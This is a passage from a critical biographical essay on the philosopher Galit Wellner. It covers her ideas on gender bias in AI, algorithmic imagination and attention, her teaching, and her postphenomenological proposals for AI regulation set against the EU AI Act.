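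"Machine education" is the least developed remedy, but Wellner told Rändi it may have the biggest potential. In machine learning, a developer acts as a teacher and tells the algorithm which parameters matter. Education would add self-reflection and the ability to forecast what might happen in different social settings. Wellner imagines software that supervises the main system as a "moral compass", finding biases and altering the dataset. She admits that it is hard to reduce an ethical question to yes-or-no decisions.

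The idea looks less remote than it did in 2022. Developers now train language models partly by having a model criticize and revise answers according to written principles. This resembles her supervising software, although it changes the model's behaviour more than its dataset. The method does not determine who should write the principles.

The problem persists. UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, warned in June 2026 that AI is reproducing old gender stereotypes, as Carmo (2026) reports in *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals*. We can't tell from this warning whether Wellner's remedies work, since nobody has applied them together. But UN Women's advice is close to hers. According to IPS News, it wants gender equality to be part of every stage of AI, from development to governance. That June, the Unstereotype Alliance, an advertising initiative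 that UN Women convenes, gave marketers a guide to catching bias each time they use generative AI. Marketers can use it to check their work before publication, when an ombudsman can't yet act.

### Algorithmic imagination

Wellner began working on imagination at almost the same time as on gender bias. In January 2018 she spoke in Nijmegen on "post-imagination" in Ihde and Stiegler, at a meeting that brought the two philosophers together, and in May she gave a talk called "Algorithmic imagination". She uses this term for imagining in which people and algorithms both take part.

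She starts from Immanuel Kant's distinction between reproductive imagination, which brings back what the senses once supplied, and productive imagination, which shapes sensory material into something meaningful. Productive imagination uses a schema, Kant's term for a rule that connects a general concept to particular images. The schema for "dog" lets someone picture a dog without picturing any specific one. In *Digital Imagination*, Wellner (2021) suggests that AI algorithms appear to follow Kant's account. A system trained on thousands of dog pictures also ends up with something like a general rule for producing new ones. If software can do this, she argues, philosophers have to revise their idea of imagination to allow for how people and technologies shape each other.

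Wellner draws on Ihde and Stiegler for the revision. Ihde's early work connects imagination to the body and to points of view. Each new way of seeing the Necker cube, for example, is a new point of view on the same lines. According to Wellner, his later writing describes technologies that add a layer to reality instead of a new angle on it. A radio telescope, for instance, shows radiation that no eye could see from anywhere. Wellner takes from Stiegler the idea that human faculties have a technical history, so that imagination changes as the available devices change.

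She concludes that modern imagination looked for new points of view, while digital imagination works in layers. An architect using design software can show or hide the pipes, wiring and furniture, and see the same building in different combinations. With AI, the software fills layers with data and suggests links between them. People add new layers, recombine the old ones and decide what the result means.

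Her chapter for de Boer and Zwier gives two further examples, Google's Deep Dream Generator and cryptocurrency. The generator alters a picture in repeated rounds, each adding a layer and making it more like a hallucination. The user starts the process but doesn't direct it. Cryptocurrency shows how little perception may matter. A digital coin is worth the same on a phone as on a computer, and its owner mostly imagines the future, such as what the money could buy.

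Wellner co-edited *The Philosophy of Imagination*, published by Bloomsbury in 2024, with Geoffrey Dierckxsens and Marco Arienti, and organized a panel to launch it in Tallinn that May. Her chapter in it is called "Can algorithms imagine?" In her chapter for de Boer and Zwier, she asks how an algorithm could imagine without a body. She answers that the people involved contribute the body, so the algorithm doesn't have to do all the imagining. For example, Shimon, a robot that improvises jazz, would play differently in a club with a live audience than in a laboratory.

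In *Can AI imagine?*, the philosopher Michael Stuart lists the usual replies: that AI obviously can, that it obviously can't, and that it doesn't matter. Wellner's position differs from all three. It doesn't require crediting software with an inner life, but it makes the question harder to answer, because a paintbrush also takes part in painting and nobody says that it paints. To show that an algorithm contributes more than a brush, she would need to say which contributions count as imagining. Her best candidate is the schema, a general rule for producing images of a kind of thing, such as dogs, because a brush has no such rule.

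Wellner's use of "layers" is more problematic because the word covers three different things. In design software, layers are pictures that a user can see and switch off. In a neural network, they are stages of calculation, and the user sees none of the stages between the input and the output. In Deep Dream, they are successive versions of one picture. A model that fits design software well doesn't automatically explain an image generator. Wellner also holds that technology reshapes human faculties, yet she leaves meaning to people without explaining why technology wouldn't reshape their ability to find it.

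### Redefining attention

The chapter for de Boer and Zwier, *Artificial Intelligence and the Need to Redefine Human Traits*, grew out of a workshop talk in Twente in September 2023. It applies the layered model to attention as well, returning to the "multi-attentions" of her work on phoning while driving. She now asks why philosophers assumed that attention has one object, and traces the assumption to their focus on the body.

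Husserl described attention as a ray of light. Merleau-Ponty objected that a searchlight only reveals what is already there and would reveal the same things a second time, whereas people notice something different when they look again. He thought that attention first creates the field in which it can move. Wellner agrees with the objection but thinks that he, too, assumed one body with one attention. Eye trackers rely on the same assumption, treating the direction of a person's gaze as the direction of their attention and so leaving out whatever the person is listening to. She proposes treating each sense and each device as a layer, with experience made up of several layers at once. According to the publisher's summary, Wellner wants this to replace phenomenology's first-person perspective.

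She then turns to "attention" in AI, where the term means a method for giving some parts of the input more weight than others. She argues that developers uncritically adopted the searchlight model of attention and built systems that focus on one thing at a time, and she urges them to build systems with multiple attentions. Her criticism was already out of date when the chapter appeared in October 2024. Most language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. It weighs all the words in a passage against one another, in several different ways in parallel. This is closer to her own picture of attention, spread over many objects in different degrees, than to Husserl's ray of light.

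Her proposal about people doesn't depend on that mistake. She suggests adding "embrainment relations" to Ihde's list, for technologies that affect the mind more than the body. The philosopher Rosi Braidotti coined "embrainment" in 2013 without developing it. Wellner is unsure about the word because she wants to draw attention to the mind, and "embrainment" still ties the mind to an organ of the body.

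## Teaching in Tel Aviv and Holon, and work on AI regulation (2014–2026)

Wellner's first research post after her doctorate was a fellowship in the education department of Ben-Gurion University in 2015 and 2016. According to her CV, the main source for this part of her career, she then taught at several institutions at once (four in 2017). She worked at the NB Haifa School of Design until 2021 and in a master's programme on the arts at the Bezalel Academy in Jerusalem until 2022. She also held short posts at two private colleges near Tel Aviv, and has been an adjunct professor in Tel Aviv University's multidisciplinary humanities programme since 2016. In 2022 she became a senior lecturer at Holon Institute of Technology (HIT), which gave her an award for excellence in 2023–24.

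Wellner has taught many future designers, engineers and economists, and her courses draw on her earlier careers as well as on philosophy. She taught business law in Haifa and teaches intellectual property law to education students in Holon. She also regularly teaches financial technology, including a lecture course in Holon and a Tel Aviv seminar called "From bitcoin to Robinhood" (Robinhood is a share-trading app). She taught "Gender, race and algorithms" in Tel Aviv in 2021 and 2022, soon after *Feminist AI* appeared. She teaches AI ethics to about ten science students at HIT, and in 2024–25 she taught it to 41 students at Ono College who were studying for an LLM, the law degree she took in the 1990s.

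### Policy work

Wellner had dealt with regulation at the fibre council, and returned to it as a member of the stakeholder board of SHERPA, the EU project on AI ethics, from 2020 to 2021. In January 2022 she lectured to Israel's national AI programme on how the country should regulate AI. That year she also joined "AI Regulation in Israel", a community at the Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology. Her CV lists her as its academic manager, but TU Graz calls the community a forum and Wellner its academic advisor, which suggests a less executive role.

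The community is probably the same body as "SinergAI", which she describes in her CV as the ministry's forum for AI regulation. She spoke there in July 2024 about AI hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce. According to Reichman University's *Responsible AI* (2025), a "Synerg AI Community" helped organize a conference on regulation and innovation in February 2025. The speakers included officials from the justice, health and education ministries and people from Microsoft Israel and the insurer Lemonade. If these are all one community, part of its work is to bring regulators, companies and academics together, though there is no sign that it drafts rules.

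Such meetings are useful in Israel because of how the country has chosen to regulate AI. The innovation and justice ministries wrote its first comprehensive AI policy, according to *Israel ICT Policy on Artificial Intelligence Regulation and Ethics*, from the US government's International Trade Administration. The policy leaves most AI regulation to the existing regulators of each field, according to *Proactive caution*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A government knowledge centre coordinates them, and a steering committee sets the strategy. Bank and hospital regulators therefore each have to work out how AI changes their own field, and might well want a general map of its risks.

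### Reversing the arrow

In *A Postphenomenological Guide to AI Regulation*, Wellner starts from the history of the EU's AI Act. The first draft, from April 2021, listed uses of AI and ranked them by the harm they might do. After ChatGPT became popular, legislators had to add generative AI to the text, in negotiations that lasted until December 2023. (Wellner says the European Parliament approved the Act in June 2023, but that vote only settled Parliament's negotiating position. It gave final approval in March 2024.) She concludes that a list of uses can be out of date before it becomes law. She proposes sorting the risks by how a person relates to the system, hoping that new products will fit relations regulators already know.

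Her diagrams use her *I–algorithm–dataset* formula and reverse Ihde's arrow of intentionality to point at the person. The reversed arrow shows the algorithm selecting, judging or steering. She thinks AI directs people more strongly than earlier technologies did.

At an automated border gate, for example, an algorithm attaches a name to a traveller's face and may refuse them entry. Wellner calls this an *algorithmic bodily relation*, and it corresponds to Ihde's embodiment:

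(I ← algorithm) → dataset

The bracket joins the person and the algorithm because the software adds an identity to the face. The arrow on the right means the picture and the result go back into the dataset to improve later matches. Wellner's other examples include step counters and software that infers a person's mood from their typing speed. Investment banks have used such software to restrain brokers during sharp market movements. The resemblance to embodiment is rather weak, since nobody perceives the world through a border gate as they do through glasses. Wellner replies that the algorithm extends a digital representation of the body, whereas glasses extend the senses.

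*Maximum opacity* corresponds to the hermeneutic relation, in which someone reads a device such as a thermometer:

I ← (algorithm – dataset)

Here people take a newsfeed, a translation or a list of job advertisements as a picture of the world, but can't see how the system produced it. Companies keep their algorithms secret, and even developers don't always understand what a system has learned. The bracket joins algorithm and dataset because it is hard to tell which caused a result.

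Wellner's best evidence is again the Facebook experiment by Ali and his colleagues. They made five versions of each job advertisement, four showing people of different gender and race and one showing nobody. The lumber jobs reached an audience that was mostly male and over 70% white, while the janitor jobs reached one that was mostly female and over 75% Black. Wellner argues that a system like this helps to produce the unequal job market it displays. But the experiment also suggests that "maximum" is too strong a word, because outsiders can test even a secret algorithm. Ali and his colleagues found the bias without access to Facebook's code, by buying advertisements and checking who saw them.

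The counterpart to the alterity relation, in which the device is a partner in an exchange, is called *"her"*, presumably after the 2013 film about a man who falls in love with his operating system:

I ← algorithm (– dataset)

A cash machine gives only a few fixed responses, while a chatbot can hold something close to a human conversation. Wellner warns that the conversation may have a purpose, such as getting the user to buy something. Her detailed examples are simpler, and include Gmail suggesting "him" to refer to an investor. She treats accepting or rejecting a suggestion as a turn in a "quasi-dialogue". The emails people send then become data for the system, so it could keep suggesting "him" even if the number of women investors rose.

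In Ihde's background relation, a person forgets about the heating while it works. In *background collection*, it is the person who drops into the background:

(I ←) algorithm → dataset

Wellner's examples are the analysis of browsing histories, medical systems that learn from huge collections of X-rays, and platform work. Uber and Airbnb put the passenger or guest before the driver or host. Some drivers and hosts get fewer or worse-paid opportunities because of their gender or race, and they can't easily find this out.

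This diagram departs furthest from Ihde's method. Its brackets show how little the driver counts for the company. They can't stand for what has slipped out of the driver's attention, because an Uber driver pays close attention to the app all day. The claim about power is worth making, but the diagrams are hard to compare when brackets mean attention in one and importance in another.

### Relegation and the critics

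Wellner calls what the four relations have in common *relegation*, meaning delegation that a technology imposes on its user. A driver delegates a task by asking a navigation app for a route, but CV-screening software makes a decision that affects a job applicant who has delegated nothing. She had introduced the term in a 2020 chapter on augmented reality, and later found that Sara Ahmed had used the same word in 2006 for a failure to notice something.

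She uses the idea to answer the objection that her reversed arrow makes the user a "passive subject", a phrase she takes from Jesper Aagaard. She replies that users can't resist relegation, so it makes no difference whether they are active or passive. This is convincing for the job advertisements, because nobody can protest against an advertisement they never saw. It is less convincing for autocomplete, because Wellner herself describes women resisting WhatsApp's masculine suggestions by rejecting them, even if doing so is tiresome. Relegation would be a more useful term if it came in degrees, depending on whether people can notice a decision, refuse it or appeal against it.

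The reversed arrow also leaves out what the person does. In all four diagrams, the only arrow between person and algorithm points at the person, even though someone who types a search query or a message to a chatbot has acted first. Wellner says that human and technological intentionality can work together, and she wants regulators to make sure that they do, so an arrow in each direction would have fitted her view better.

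Two older criticisms concern postphenomenology as a whole. In 2015, Bantwal Rao and three colleagues objected that it neglects power, and Diane Michelfelder pointed out that it concentrates on users even though developers actively shape technologies. Wellner accepts both points and draws on Verbeek and Rosenberger to address them. Verbeek had argued that technologies take part in moral decisions because they shape how people see a situation. Rosenberger had studied street benches whose design stops homeless people from sleeping on them. Both consider the people who design or order a device. Wellner also adopts the demand of Andrew Feenberg, a critical theorist of technology, that the public should have a say in development.

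Someone who can't lie down on a bench notices immediately, but a person given an unfair insurance quote may never learn that it is unfair. The people affected are therefore often unable to complain, which is Wellner's strongest reason for wanting regulators to step in.

Her diagrams still omit the developer. The arrow starts from the algorithm, even where a company chose what it should maximize. Wellner does write that people shape and direct a technology's intentionality, so she has an answer to this criticism. But a regulator who used only her diagrams would not learn whom to hold responsible.

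### What she asks of regulators

Wellner turns her four relations into advice by asking three political questions from a 2020 chapter by Verbeek about each one. The questions concern how technologies shape the space where people meet, what people can do there, and which issues they come to care about.

She wants the rules on bodily data to depend on the purpose of its use. Identifying people from a distance at a demonstration should be regulated differently from identifying them for personalized shopping. If someone invented a way to identify people remotely by their genes, the same rules could apply without a new law. For opaque systems, she again calls for disclosure that leaves trade secrets intact. She also asks governments to cooperate because false news crosses borders. The AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are bots. Wellner would also require them to disclose the context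 and purpose of the conversation, especially if the purpose is political.

Wellner's most specific proposal, which concerns background collection, is to make political advertisements aimed at small groups open to everyone during elections. Otherwise, nobody outside those groups sees the advertisements or can answer them. The EU had already adopted a law with a similar aim in 2024, which provides for a public archive of online political advertisements. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, which suggests that companies may drop a service rather than make it transparent.

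She also wants compensation for people who suffer from relegation, whether they lose money or have their rights infringed. She doesn't say who should pay or how anyone would prove the harm, which would be difficult for people who can't tell that a system has treated them unfairly.

Krištofík (2026) challenges the EU's approach on different grounds in *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that the approach depends on an outdated division between humans and machines, and wants the law to protect non-human actors and the environment too. Wellner also doubts that division, since she attributes intentionality to technologies, but her proposals are all meant to benefit people.

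The guide had eight citations on Google Scholar by May 2026. *Editorial for the Topical Collection "Postphenomenology in the Age of AI"* (Mykhailov, 2025) calls it "pioneering" and credits Wellner with developing "future-proof" legislation. Mykhailov, who edited the collection in which the guide appeared, is right that few postphenomenologists have written about regulation. But he had co-written an article with Wellner in 2023, and her guide offers a way of classifying risks, which would need considerable further work to become legislation.

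### The AI Act and later risks

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, after the journal had accepted Wellner's article but before it came out. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The rules for high-risk uses, which include hiring, were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring software. It did so mainly because the technical standards weren't ready, a problem that a better classification of risks would not have solved.

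The Act is also more flexible than Wellner suggests. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list without a new law if they fall within the fields the Act already names. The Act also bans most software that infers employees' emotions from their bodies, which probably covers the system that monitored brokers' typing. In 2021, however, it had no place for a product with no fixed use. Wellner's relations handle such products better, since ChatGPT fits "her" without any change to the map.

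Her map has two weaknesses as a basis for law. It doesn't rank anything, so a step counter and a border gate come under the same relation, although only the gate can keep a person out of a country. The relations also overlap. Wellner puts autocomplete under "her" and later also under maximum opacity, but a company would need to know which duties applied. Regulators could use her relations to look for risks they had missed, but they would still need something like the Act's ranking to decide what to do about them.

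The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is a fair test of how well the map handles later risks. It names four especially serious ones: harmful manipulation, cyber attacks, help with making weapons of mass destruction, and loss of human control over AI. Manipulation fits "her" well, as does the emotional dependence that some people develop on chatbots. The other three don't fit any of the relations. When a model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, the user gets what they wanted and the victims may never have dealt with the model. Wellner's "I" is the person whom the system observes, informs or talks to, so her map leaves out harm that a willing user does to others. It has the same gap for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own and can affect people who don't know the agents exist.

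Wellner says very little in the guide about AI as a threat to humanity. In one sentence of the introduction, she mentions public letters that warned of it and cites the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter, which called for a pause in giant AI experiments. She uses the letters to show that even the possibility of a risk can come as a surprise, and doesn't say whether she agrees with them.

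In a footnote to that sentence, Wellner goes further and writes that AI, because of its technological intentionality, might be a risk in itself as well as something that passes on risks from elsewhere. This idea doesn't require a conscious machine, and many researchers who worry about losing control of AI don't assume one either. But she doesn't return to the idea, and her advice is about disclosure, bias, data collection and elections. Following it up would have required her to ask what regulators should do about a system that acts against everyone's wishes, including its developer's.

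### Emergencies, 6G and "Postphenomenology 2.0"

Since the guide, much of Wellner's policy work has concerned emergencies. In February 2025 she discussed AI in national resilience systems with Orit Farkash-Hacohen, who chaired the Israeli parliament's AI committee. On 13 March the Van Leer Institute Press in Jerusalem published *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in States of Emergency: A critical view*, a 52-page report she wrote with Yael Eylat Van Essen of HIT. The report grew out of research on AI and resilience that the two began at the institute in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. In July they held a meeting at HIT on how to put the report into practice. Their article "Disaster and automation: From Covid-19 to October 7" extends the subject to the Hamas attack of 2023 and the war that followed.

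The war also led her to more empirical work. With the statistician Ron Kenett and others, she analyzed social media posts by people evacuated from northern Israel for signs of resilience. She and Olya Kudina are editing a collection of articles on how technology helps people keep up daily life in wartime. Wellner's CV lists the collection as forthcoming in 2026.

She is also a participant in a European study of security and privacy in 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. University College Dublin and 14 other institutions share the €1.5 million grant, and her CV lists her part as €46,000. In spring 2025 she supervised Rasleen Kour's three-month postdoctoral project on privacy in 6G networks that use AI. Of two smaller studies from the same year, one is about patients who consult AI about their health and the other is about girls who drop out of Olympic sports.

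Wellner's other recent work suggests what she thinks needs revising in postphenomenology, though her CV doesn't describe the content of "Postphenomenology 2.0", her project with Rosenberger. Her project at TU Graz aims to bring together research combining postphenomenology with feminist theory, because she thinks the philosophy of technology has been slower to take up gender than the philosophy of science. In the guide she also suggested that AI might require postphenomenologists to expand the experiencing "I" into a "we". In September 2025 she and Richard Lewis organized panels on "Rethinking the 'I' in postphenomenology" at a meeting of the Society for Social Studies of Science. A "we" could include the people her map leaves out if it covers the people an AI system affects as well as its users.
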